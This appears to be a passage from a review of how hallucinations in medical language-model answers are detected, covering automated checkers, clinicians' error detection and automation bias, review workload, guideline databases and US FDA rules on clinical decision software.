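Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *M-Eval*, use no graph but grade the studies themselves. Their checker collects PubMed articles on a claim and gives each a reliability score. A systematic review starts with 7 points and a randomized trial with 6. Recent articles gain up to one point, and each flaw in the method, such as missing data or a lack of blinding, costs 0.3. A model then decides whether each article supports the claim (+1), contradicts it (−1) or does neither (0):

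claim score = sum over the articles of stance × reliability

This rule at least distinguishes a trial from weaker evidence, which the scores of FAITH and MedRAGChecker do not. But weaker studies can still outweigh a trial. If one trial with 6 points contradicts the flecainide claim and three weaker studies with 3 points each support it, the total is +3 and the claim passes.

M-Eval imitates a meta-analysis, which normally gives more weight to studies with more precise results. Abstracts rarely report the figures needed to calculate precision, so M-Eval treats all studies as equally precise. A trial with 50 patients therefore counts as much as one with 1,500.

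Several papers may also come from the same trial. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that language models give such papers too much weight, and that recognizing their common origin doesn't solve the problem. The arrhythmia trial produced at least three papers. Counting each as separate evidence would have supported the right verdict on flecainide, but doing the same with papers from a flawed trial would strengthen a wrong verdict.

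M-Eval checks five claims per answer and accepts the answer only if all five pass. With Qwen2.5-14B as the judge, it accepted only about 10% of the correct answers. A fully correct answer would have about the same chance of being accepted if each of its five claims had a 63% chance of passing, independently of the others.

In one group of 2,000 answers, 24% of which were correct, M-Eval with this judge judged 72.1% correctly, but rejecting every answer would have scored 76%. The paper also reports 72.1% accuracy for a second group, in which 54% of the answers were correct. But accepting 10% of the correct answers and rejecting 91% of the wrong ones would give an accuracy of only about 47% in that group, so these figures can't all belong to it.

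In a smaller experiment with Llama 3 8B, replacing the reliability scores with random numbers lowered accuracy from 62.75% to 60.78% in one set of answers and from 53.49% to 48.39% in another. With about 150 answers in each set, these differences are too small to show that grading the studies helped.

### When the graph lacks the fact

A missing edge in a knowledge graph may mean that a relation doesn't exist or only that nobody has recorded it. *Aligning Multimodal Patient Evidence with Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Clinical LLMs* (2026) measures the effect of confusing the two. The researchers asked a model 720 questions about whether a medical relation exists and gave it lists of edges from the PrimeKG graph.

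| Edges given to the model | Existing relations recognized | Non-existent relations rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 12 | 48.3% | 95.3% | 71.8% |
| All | 91.1% | 91.4% | 91.3% |

When given a short list, the model seems to have treated every relation missing from it as false. PrimeKG records a median of 43 side effects per drug, so a list of 12 left out the correct one in 78% of the questions where one existed. On side-effect questions, balanced accuracy was 64.2% with the short list and 72.5% with no list. Warning the model that the list might be incomplete helped with only one type of question. The complete lists worked well partly because the correct answers also came from PrimeKG, whereas a real claim may concern a side effect that PrimeKG doesn't contain.

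Some systems that answer questions from a graph let a language model fill in missing edges from memory. A checker that did this could add "flecainide prevents sudden death" to the graph and then use it as evidence. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proposes a safer rule for general knowledge graphs, in which the system searches for text that supports the missing edge, checks it for conflicts with the graph, and abstains if there is no support.

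Graphs of mechanisms also have gaps. *CausalOdyssey* (2026), a system for identifying rare diseases, checks whether a biological pathway that a model cites connects a gene to the proposed disease. The check doesn't use a language model, so a persuasive explanation can't influence the result. The system's graph covers 3,967 of 5,250 genes (75.6%), and most of the rest are poorly studied or produce no protein. The check suits diagnosis, where the question is whether a connection exists, but it would not show whether a treatment that acts on the pathway helps patients.

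A graph used for this kind of checking has to record effects separately from associations, and deaths separately from measurements such as heart rhythm. The *Framework for Grounding Healthcare LLMs in a Causal Knowledge Graph* (2026) does this for cardiovascular care. It has 65 edges for "causes an increase in", 82 for "causes a decrease in" and only 18 for "is associated with", and it links claims to the studies behind them. Another nine edges record factors that change a treatment's effect, which could be used to show that a result holds only for certain patients.

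Such a graph could include the statements that flecainide decreases extra heartbeats and that it increases deaths after a heart attack, with the trial attached to the second statement. A checker would then find the contradiction without following any chain of mechanisms. But someone has to enter each result first, and this pilot contains 257 statements from 15 sources.

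## What clinicians and patients notice when they check answers

Researchers graded most of the checkers described so far against human labels, and systems such as CHECK send doubtful cases to a person. Both practices rely on people to notice false statements in medical answers.

### Errors that first readers miss

In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) tested this assumption on 541 chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections, most of them several paragraphs long. Gemma 3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 wrote the answers, and GPT-4.1 was told to insert an error. Twenty readers, who were medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers, first went through the answers section by section and marked errors. GPT-5 then checked the same sections. Where the readers disagreed with each other or with GPT-5, general practitioners and fact-checkers separately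 decided whether the section contained an error.

| Who looked for errors | Share of errors found, if the doctors are right | Share of errors found, if the fact-checkers are right |
|---|---|---|
| Medical professionals | 12% | 11% |
| Students | 22% | 23% |
| AI researchers | 37% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59% | 65% |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 74% |

The medical professionals found the fewest errors, perhaps because they relied on what they already knew. The students and AI researchers had to look up at least one source for each answer. The groups read different sections, so their ranking is less certain than the finding that all three had low recall. The figures for the two models come from new runs that were not used to select the disputed sections. GPT-5's original run scored higher, at 71% and 80%, but 389 of the 834 disputed sections were under review only because that run had flagged them.

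The readers' recall is probably somewhat better than the table suggests. They were instructed not to verify references, whereas the doctors could count a nonexistent publication as a minor error. The doctors also saw comments from earlier readers and GPT-5. They found errors in 65% of cases before reading the comments and in another 20% afterwards, when they were instructed to assume that the comments were correct. But they had already found major errors in 35% of cases before reading the comments, so some of the errors the first readers missed were serious.

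Incomplete labels can make a good checker look useless. The first readers unanimously marked an error in only six sections. GPT-5 had a precision of 2% when measured against the sections on which they all agreed. After the doctors settled the disputed sections, the same output had a precision of 90%.

Cecil and Freedman found a similar problem in MedExpert, an existing collection of chatbot answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. GPT-5 flagged 65 sections that the original annotators had passed, and doctors found errors in 51 of them. Some errors were unlikely to hurt anyone, such as a claim about the use of stirrups during amniocentesis, but another misdescribed how much bleeding is normal after the procedure. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* reported very low precision on clinician-marked answers about similar subjects, which may be partly because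 the clinicians also overlooked errors. The cardiology audit used one internist's blind review to estimate how many errors the judge missed. If the internist overlooked some too, the judge missed more than the audit estimated.

People are even less likely to notice errors when they judge an answer as a whole. The first readers also rated each complete answer for accuracy, and these ratings correlated only moderately with the share of sections that contained errors (−0.39). For answers of one or two sections with an error in every section, the most common rating was "fully accurate". Patients probably also form an overall impression without checking each statement.

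### Experts, laypeople and older models

In *MEDHALU* (Agarwal, Jin and colleagues, 2026), medical experts detected hallucinations better than the models did. GPT-3.5 wrote answers to 2,077 health questions, and about three quarters of the answers contained a deliberate hallucination. Thirty people with medical degrees and 30 laypeople judged a sample of 500 answers. Each person had two hours for 50 answers, or 2.4 minutes per answer. The table gives macro F1 for three sets of questions.

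| | HealthQA | LiveQA | MedicationQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical experts | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Laypeople | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Llama 2 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The experts did much better than GPT-4 on HealthQA, whose short questions come from articles on a health website. They did only slightly better on LiveQA, which contains much longer, real questions from the public, though only about 60 of the sampled answers came from that set.

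Some of the experts' apparent mistakes may be faults in the labels. For example, one answer to a question about hydrogen peroxide in a broken eardrum is labelled a hallucination, but its warning that the peroxide can cause damage is vague and hardly false. Agarwal and colleagues defend their labels by reporting a kappa of 0.83 between the experts and the intended hallucinations. But kappa can't be higher than raw agreement, and the experts' accuracy was at most 81%, so the two figures must describe different comparisons.

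The most obvious reason the two studies disagree is that they used different models. GPT-4 is several generations older than GPT-5, and it was used without references, while the experts consulted medical ones. The errors were also easier to notice. One answer claimed that long exposure to cold is the main cause of pneumonia, a much cruder error than a wrong detail in an otherwise correct paragraph. People may also search harder when most answers contain an error.

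Medical training alone is of limited help in detecting hallucinations. Colson and Ballard cite a study in which final-year medical students correctly evaluated a median of 56% of model-written responses when they had to justify their judgement. In another, trainees in general practice identified constructed hallucinations with 55% accuracy. MedFabric's annotators, who had biomedical training, also did little better than guessing.

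### When experts disagree about the verdict

Two readers who take more time and have the evidence at hand may still reach different verdicts. In *Decide less, communicate more*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked five clinical experts to verify health claims posted on Reddit. For each claim, the experts saw the original post and the abstracts of ten randomized trials selected by a search. They rated each abstract's relevance, then chose one of six verdicts ranging from "supports" to "refutes", including one for claims with no relevant abstracts.

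After hours of meetings to discuss earlier disagreements, all five experts judged the same five claims in the final round. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.714 on whether a trial tested the relevant treatment, 0.200 on whether it measured the relevant outcome, and 0.124 on the verdict.

The kappa of 0.124 overstates how much the experts disagreed. They chose "no relevant abstracts" in 20 of 25 judgements, and unanimously for three of the five claims. When 80% of judgements fall into one category, two experts will agree at least 64% of the time by chance, so this kappa corresponds to raw agreement of roughly 70%. The experts mostly agreed that the trials did not settle the claims. When they could judge the claims from their own clinical knowledge instead, their agreement was worse than chance, with a kappa of −0.184.

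Many disagreements arose because the claims were vague. One person wrote that herbs help with "regulating the cycle", which some experts took to mean relieving menstrual symptoms and others took to mean skipping menstruation. Another person claimed that pineapple juice is good for sinus problems, without saying whether relief should be immediate or gradual. Someone has to decide what such a claim means before more evidence can settle it.

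Other claims were clear enough, but no trial was likely to test them. One person with epilepsy suspected that grapefruit changes how two seizure drugs work. A pharmacist would look this up in a drug-interaction reference, not in a collection of trials, so a broader library would have made some of these claims verifiable. Joseph and colleagues conclude that a checker should talk with the person and clarify the question instead of issuing a single verdict. Their evidence comes from laypeople's posts, and a chatbot's claims may be more specific. However, chatbots also write that something "helps" or "supports" health, and someone checking a finished answer can't ask the chatbot what it meant.

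The reviewers that Cecil and Freedman recruited had similar trouble. When two doctors judged the same disputed section, they agreed 81% of the time, but they called nearly every section wrong, so chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement. Fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time. Doctors can do better on a more closely defined task. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), two oncologists checked whether an automatic scorer had correctly graded answers about cancer treatment. They agreed on 22 of the 25 items they both reviewed, with a weighted kappa of 0.757.

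### Doctors who approve wrong advice

Doctors usually read an AI draft or recommendation between other tasks, to decide whether to accept it rather than to look for errors. In a simulation by Biro and colleagues, summarized in PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI drafts of replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained false statements or potentially harmful omissions, and at least 13 physicians missed the problem in each. According to Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), physicians sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited, yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply with an error.

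All the physicians worked from drafts, so the simulation doesn't measure how many mistakes they would have made writing their own replies, but it shows that having a doctor approve each message is a weak safeguard. A checker that verified every sentence would also miss the omissions.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite contrary information. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that attributes this bias to how people allocate attention. People skip their own checks most often when they have a lot to do. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. A long medical answer is hard to verify because it contains many claims to check, most of which would turn out to be correct.

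Wrong AI suggestions can greatly reduce radiologists' accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Real systems may be wrong less often, which would reduce the number of mistakes but also give doctors less reason to stay alert.

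Physicians trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. The second group's diagnostic reasoning was significantly worse. Patel, who writes the newsletter *AI-Rx*, puts the first group's score at 84.9% and the difference at 14 percentage points. Both groups had access to the model, so the difference reflects the wrong advice rather than the use of AI itself. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

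### Trust is not detection

Answers might be easier to check if they were split into claims, each linked to its source. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2025) proposed such a system in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering through Atomic Fact Checking*. In May 2026, a partly overlapping group, Adams, Marx and colleagues, reported a randomized trial of the idea with 356 clinicians, who gave 7,476 ratings of their trust in AI treatment recommendations. Splitting the recommendations into claims linked to guidelines raised the share of clinicians who expressed trust from 26.9% to 66.5%. More traditional explanations had smaller effects.

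The abstract reports only whether clinicians trusted the recommendations, not whether they recognized wrong ones, so the result doesn't establish that the format helped them detect errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and clinicians follow the ones they trust. If the format raised trust equally in right and wrong recommendations, the number of wrong ones they followed would rise from about 27 to 67. The format would be safer only if it raised trust mainly in the correct recommendations.

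The flecainide answer shows why this may not happen. Its two true medical claims could each link to a real paper, and a doctor who followed both links might trust the false conclusion more.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured the effect of wrong advice on physicians. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. After each answer, they saw the answer from a system based on Llama 4 Scout, along with the passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported the system's answer and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 correct ones to wrong ones.

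| | At least one passage seemed to support the system's answer | No passage seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| System right, physician wrong at first: physician adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| System wrong, physician right at first: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians were good at resisting a wrong answer when its citations looked irrelevant, but they usually accepted the answer when a citation seemed to support it. Such a citation may only match the answer's topic, like the passages that rank highest in a similarity search.

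The second row includes only 48 decisions, and causation could run in the other direction. The physicians judged the passages after seeing the system's answer, so those already inclined to change their minds may have judged the passages more generously. All the physicians saw citations, so the study also can't show whether they would have resisted wrong answers better without citations. Chanda and colleagues call for experiments that vary the correctness of the answer and the quality of the citations separately.

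Seventeen abandoned answers out of 48 is a high rate, but they make up only 2.3% of all 736 decisions. Studies of automation bias use both kinds of denominator, which makes their results hard to compare. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a rate of about 7% among pathology experts, which looks low next to the radiologists' results because it counts 38 reversals among all 560 assessments, including those where the AI was right. On that measure, the pathology experts did worse than the physicians in the skin study. Correct AI advice led them to fix only 29 assessments, so the advice did more harm than good in this respect.

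Randomized evidence also suggests that persuasive explanations can do harm. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave 111 novice medical students correct explanations, misleading ones or none. Misleading explanations significantly reduced diagnostic accuracy, and correct ones did not significantly improve it. The students were not reliably more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, so asking such readers to double-check only when they feel unsure would not solve the problem. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a similar result for clinicians, whose accuracy fell when they received biased AI recommendations, even with visual explanations.

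Experience helps when readers can compare an explanation with what they know. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that experienced primary care physicians resisted wrong AI diagnoses better than medical students did. Readers who know less may treat the explanation itself as evidence that the answer is right. Most patients are in this position and can't tell whether a fluent account of a drug's mechanism leaves out a trial that refutes it.

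Clinicians can also use displayed evidence to catch mistakes. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a study in nephrology and obstetrics, clinicians tested the system by examining the evidence behind its output, and their trust fell sharply when they saw something illogical. But those errors were visible in the evidence on the screen, whereas the flecainide answer doesn't cite the trial a doctor needs.

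## Using language models in evidence-based medicine when detection is imperfect

Checkers raise false alarms and miss errors, and the doctors who read the answers miss many too. A clinic that uses language models anyway has to decide which claims its staff should read.

### The review load for 1,000 answers

The cardiology audit gives enough figures to estimate the work. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, the judge refuted 606 claims in 1,920 checked answers and accepted 14,274. Scaled to 1,000 answers, the numbers are:

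| | Claims |
|---|---|
| Refuted by the judge | 316 |
| Refuted and wrong | 148 |
| Refuted by mistake, or correct by another source or edition | 168 |
| Accepted by the judge | 7,434 |
| Accepted but wrong | about 235 (49 to 502) |

If a reviewer needs two minutes per claim, reading the 316 refuted claims would take ten and a half hours, more than half of it on false alarms. Reading the accepted claims as well would take another 248 hours. The reviewer would have to open fewer answers than the number of flags suggests, because errors cluster. The 59 different errors in the audit came from only 39 of the 160 questions.

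The figure of 235 has a wide range because it depends on only five errors. People would also have more to check if they had to read the claims that the judge could not verify. If each answer contained eight claims and 8% of them were unverifiable, 1,000 answers would add 640 claims, twice the number refuted.

GPT-5.4 wrote the audited answers from memory. A newer model, or one that reads the guideline first, should make fewer errors, but then a larger share of the flags would be false. The judge flagged about 39% of the hallucinated claims and about 2.3% of the others. If the answers contained a quarter as many errors and the judge stayed the same, 1,000 answers would produce about 37 correct flags and 175 false ones. About one flag in six would be right, and reviewers might stop taking them seriously.

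### Using a second judge to set the order

The audit's second judge, GPT-5.4, reassessed all the refuted claims and a sample of 300 accepted ones. Scaling both sets to 1,000 answers shows where the errors are:

| First judge | Second judge | Claims | Wrong claims | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refutes | Refutes | 199 | 122 | 61% |
| Accepts | Refutes | 273 | 74 | 27% |
| Refutes | Does not refute | 116 | 26 | 22% |
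| Accepts | Does not refute | 7,162 | 161 | 2% |

If the clinic's staff read all 588 claims in the first three groups, they could find 222 of the 383 wrong ones, or 58%. Reading only the claims that both judges refute would take a third of the time but would find 32% of the errors. A second judge can therefore reduce false alarms if both judges must refute a claim, or help catch more errors if either can flag one.

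The second group is the most useful addition. To find 74 errors by picking accepted claims at random, a reviewer would have to read about 2,300 claims. The 27% is a rough estimate, though, because it is based on three wrong claims out of 11, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 10% to 57%. All these figures assume that the reviewer recognizes every wrong claim.

Agreement across repeated searches also helps identify real errors. Of the claims the judge refuted under all four ways of searching the guidelines, 56% were real errors, compared with 26% of those refuted under only one. Flagging claims refuted under at least three would have caught 38 of the 59 known errors with a precision of 51%.

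Judges help most if they make different mistakes. GPT-5.4 was a poor choice in this respect because it had also written the answers. The audit avoided this kind of overlap when drafting its questions by using Qwen3-Max, a model from another company. A clinic could take the same precaution when choosing its judges.

### Reviewing only high-risk claims

Another way to save time is to read only claims that could cause serious harm, such as doses, contraindications and advice to start or stop a drug. Suppose these make up a fifth of all claims and contain a fifth of the errors. Reading only the high-risk claims that the first judge refuted would take about two hours per 1,000 answers and find 30 errors, but would miss the 47 that the judge accepted. Reading every high-risk claim would take about 52 hours and could find all 77.

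Choosing claims by risk therefore makes review cheaper, but it makes patients safer only if some of the saved time goes to claims that the judge accepted. A simple rule for setting the order is:

expected harm = chance that the claim is wrong × harm if someone acts on it

By this rule, a claim that neither judge refutes should come before one that both refute if an error in the first would do at least 27 times as much harm as an error in the second. A tenfold overdose could easily do that much more harm than a wrong publication date.

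Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, propose a method for classifying errors in medical summaries by type and clinical harm. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, a Japanese study that used the framework, reports that Asgari's team found a hallucination rate of 1.47% in GPT-4's summaries of recorded consultations and rated 44% of those hallucinations major. The Japanese study warns against comparing these figures directly with results from other tasks. If 44% also held for the cardiology answers, about 100 of the 235 missed errors would be major.

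A risk filter can also misjudge a claim. For example, a filter that looked for drug names and doses would miss two of the errors that the cardiology judge accepted. One widened the group of patients for whom exercise counts as low-risk by adding genetic variants that the guideline doesn't list. The other gave a blood-pressure target that left out 130, which the guideline includes.

### Building the guideline collection

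The checker can be no more precise than the collection it searches. For the cardiology audit, the researchers entered tables, figures and boxes by hand and compared each with the original PDF. This produced 627 records from four guidelines. Each recommendation had its class and level of evidence in separate fields, and every passage had an identifier for its exact place in the guideline.

Separate fields matter because many errors concern one detail of a recommendation. Of the 59 errors, eight gave the wrong class or level of evidence, six applied a correct statement to the wrong population, and six cited a part of the guideline that did not contain the claim. A program can compare a class or a date directly, without asking a model to interpret a paragraph. Here is a constructed record for the flecainide example, with two fields added for population and outcome:

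| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Do not use flecainide to suppress extra beats |
| Population | Adults who have had a heart attack |
| Outcome | Death |
| Class | 3 (harm) |
| Level of evidence | B |
| Edition | 2025, replaces 2019 |
| Location | Section 7, recommendation 4 |

The outcome field would show that a study of heart rhythm can't settle a claim about death. The population field would keep the checker from applying the record to someone with a healthy heart.

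Of the 606 flags, 37 arose because the claim followed a different edition of the guideline. The edition field addresses this problem. If the collection contains only the current edition, the judge can't distinguish old advice from invented advice. Keeping earlier editions, marked as replaced, lets the checker report that a claim was correct until a certain year, which a doctor would probably find more useful than "refuted".

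Such a collection takes a lot of work to build and maintain, and it covers only the questions that guidelines answer. Fifty of the refuted claims were correct according to a source outside the collection. A patient with several diseases may also fall under conflicting guidelines.

### Abstaining instead of rewriting

When the evidence is weak, a checker can leave the decision to a person. Kwok and colleagues tested such a gate on MedFabric, and accuracy rose substantially only when the gate passed half the cases to people. Clinics therefore have to plan for the work this shifts to reviewers.

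Automatic correction avoids that work but creates new errors. The cardiology system turned some correct claims into false ones, and it also weakened 11 of the 18 different claims that were correct according to another source. It kept rewriting until the judge no longer flagged a problem. Over many answers, this would remove sound advice merely because the collection didn't cover it.

A safer design leaves the answer unchanged and shows the doctor the doubtful claim next to the exact passage the judge used, with the verdict and a one-sentence reason. The doctor can then check whether the passage concerns the right patients and outcome. If the search found nothing relevant, the display should show that instead of the closest match.

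### A system for cancer guidelines

Vladika and colleagues built a system for oncology that combines several of these choices. It splits an answer into claims, checks each against a collection of medical guidelines, corrects the claims that fail, and links every claim to the most relevant passages. Medical experts rated the results, and the researchers also ran an automatic test with open-ended questions. They report that answers improved by up to 40% overall, with a hallucination detection rate of 50%.

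With a detection rate of 50%, a system would miss 50 of every 100 wrong claims. If its precision were the same as the cardiology judge's 47%, it would also raise about 56 false alarms while catching the other 50. The 40% improvement is a best result, and a better-rated answer can still contain a dangerous claim.

The cardiology paper compares the two studies and notes that clinicians in the oncology study reviewed a sample of the output, and that the study did not measure the harm its corrections caused. We therefore don't know how many good claims the oncology system damaged. In the later trial, this format raised clinicians' trust, which makes the undetected half of the errors more important.

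### What hospitals were using in 2026

Hospitals have mostly introduced language models for a different task, searching and summarizing patient records. In January 2026, the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026) reported that 1,450 of about 7,000 eligible clinicians at Stanford Health Care were using ChatEHR, a tool the hospital built to answer questions about a patient's record. About 70 clinicians at Penn Medicine were testing a similar tool, a hospital in Brussels had introduced one, and teams at Duke and the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia were developing their own.

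An August 2026 evaluation examined a summarizing tool from Epic, which makes electronic record systems, across a seven-hospital health system. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), Bodanki, Capone and colleagues collected 706 summaries and built an automatic detector that split them into small units of content. The detector flagged 11.79% of 40,452 units in 671 summaries, or about seven of the 60 units in an average summary.

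Yesil Science describes the flagged units as fabricated, but that is only a detector's classification. The researchers checked the detector against physicians on only five summaries containing 295 units. Its labels matched the physicians' on 96.95% of the units, leaving nine disagreements. If the detector was wrong equally often elsewhere, the true fabrication rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 15%, depending on whether its mistakes were false alarms or misses. High agreement is also easy to achieve here, because a detector that flagged nothing would match the physicians on roughly 88% of units.

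The tool used an average of 5.8% of a patient's notes. Many notes in a hospital record repeat each other, so this doesn't prove that the tool missed anything important. But a detector that checks only what a summary contains would not catch omissions. When the tool generated 385 summaries a second time, only 37.9% of the new summaries had the same meaning as the originals. Two doctors who open the same record could therefore read different accounts of the patient. In a survey, 97.8% of clinicians found the tool easy to use, and 45.9% were comfortable relying on it with little verification.

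In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, physicians rated 133 of 208 summaries positively and 75 negatively. Their complaints included missing information, excessive length and false statements.

Pennic (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI* that OpenEvidence, a clinical assistant that answers general medical questions, began grading its sources in July 2026 with GRADE, an established system for rating the certainty of medical evidence. The grades could help doctors distinguish a large trial from a case report. They would not necessarily expose the error in the flecainide answer, because an excellent study may contain nothing about deaths. The launch is also not evidence of how often the tool's answers are right.

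### The case for using imperfect tools

The alternative to an imperfect model is usually a busy doctor, who also makes mistakes. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* describes a comparison of physicians' and language models' summaries of 100 hospital stays. Reviewers rated the two sets about equal in overall quality and preferred neither. The models' summaries contained more errors, especially omissions and inaccuracies, but the physicians' summaries were just as likely to contain hallucination-type errors.

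Some of the physicians' supposed hallucinations may have been true. The researchers suggest that a doctor writing a summary may know things that nobody entered in the notes. A checker that compares the text only with the record would flag statements based on that knowledge, so it may overcount the physicians' hallucinations.

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 pairs of summaries from a Dutch academic hospital. The physicians' summaries were slightly more complete, the model's were slightly more concise, and the two did not differ significantly in correctness. Both reviewers trusted the physician's version in 95.5% of cases and the model's in 85.3%. The hospital had not yet introduced the tool into routine care, so the study doesn't show how carefully doctors would check its drafts once they were used to the tool.

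A pilot at NYU Langone Health suggests that measuring only how much residents edit can make AI summaries look better than physicians' summaries even when they are less accurate. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) studied a tool in Epic's record system in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model*. The pilot covered 100 admissions, and residents edited a smaller share of the AI summaries than of those written by physicians, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. Senior physicians then found more inaccuracies in the AI summaries.

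Such tools can also make the work less exhausting. Stanford University (2026) reports that in a pilot of its own summarizing tool, errors were rare and physicians had significantly less burnout. The physicians saved a modest amount of time, though less than they believed. The journalist Hughes relays the study's warning that hospitals might demand more work in response to any time saved, which could cancel the benefit.

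Delay also matters, because if a discharge summary isn't ready by a patient's next appointment, the doctor there has to decide without that record of what happened in hospital. A doctor with no time to search the literature may rely on memory, which can be out of date. In the skin-disease study by Chanda and colleagues, the AI system led physicians to correct far more answers than they spoiled. That is a gain, even though a safer system would have led them to spoil fewer.

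The case for using a language model is strongest where a draft saves effort, an error would be easy to notice, and the doctor knows the patient. It is much weaker for a patient who asks a chatbot alone about starting a drug. In the flecainide example, waiting would mean a few days with harmless symptoms or none, while acting on the answer could be fatal.

### What US regulators require

In the United States, the law treats much medical software as a device, which brings it under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Congress exempted some decision support software in 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final but nonbinding guidance from January 2026, explains the agency's reading of that exemption. Software must meet four conditions:

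1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis, a guideline or a published study.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

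According to the FDA, software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers counts as a device. The exemption also doesn't cover urgent decisions, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that the agency has not explained when a decision is "time critical", and that the guidance leaves open questions about consumer tools and AI. The guidance does mention AI techniques as one possible basis for a recommendation.

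### Is a list of citations enough?

Two examples in the guidance suggest that a list of citations does not meet the fourth condition. In both, software searches a database of clinical studies and ranks treatments for a patient, but the FDA considers the first exempt and the second a device.

| What the doctor receives | Cancer drugs (exempt) | Depression treatments (device) |
|---|---|---|
| The patient information used | Yes | Yes |
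| Full reports of the studies | Yes | No |
| A summary of each study's strength | Yes | Not mentioned |
| The studies that best match the patient | Yes | No |
| Warnings and contraindications | Yes | No |

For the cancer drugs, the summary of each study gives the number of patients, the outcome measured, and whether the study was randomized and had a comparison group. The software also explains how it selected the studies and ranked the drugs. A list of titles and links provides almost none of this information.

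If the flecainide answer cited a paper on the drug, a display that named each study's outcome would show that the paper measured extra heartbeats instead of deaths. The doctor could also notice the problem by reading the drug's warnings.

But software can formally meet the condition while doctors still miss errors, as the physicians in the skin study often did when a citation seemed to support a wrong answer. The guidance discusses automation bias and advises developers not to overload the reader, but it calls for usability tests only in some cases. Planting wrong recommendations and counting how many doctors reject them would give better evidence that doctors can review the basis independently.

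Checking can take too long even when the decision isn't urgent. At two minutes per claim, an answer with eight claims takes 16 minutes to check, which may be longer than the appointment. Ordinary decisions would then be excluded from the exemption for the same reason as urgent ones.

### Rules for generative AI

The FDA has begun to consider generative AI separately. In August 2026 it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on how to assess the risk of such devices, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The paper is not guidance and proposes no change in policy. MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market was using generative AI in a regulated way.

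Covington (2026), summarizing the paper, describes a two-dimensional framework in which risk rises as software becomes more directive or autonomous, and as the consequences of relying on a wrong output become more serious. This resembles the ordering of claims by expected harm, but it classifies a function of the software rather than a single claim. An assistant that answers any medical question could give a harmless definition and a dangerous dose in the same reply, so a single rating for its question-answering function would fit one of them badly.

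The FDA accepted comments until 19 October and received hundreds, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). One dispute is over who should be responsible for errors. Provider groups argue that technology companies should answer for the safety and performance of these devices because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). The cardiology audit supports part of that argument. It took a review of all 606 of the judge's flags to find that fewer than half were right, and a doctor who sees one flagged answer at a time has no way to discover this.
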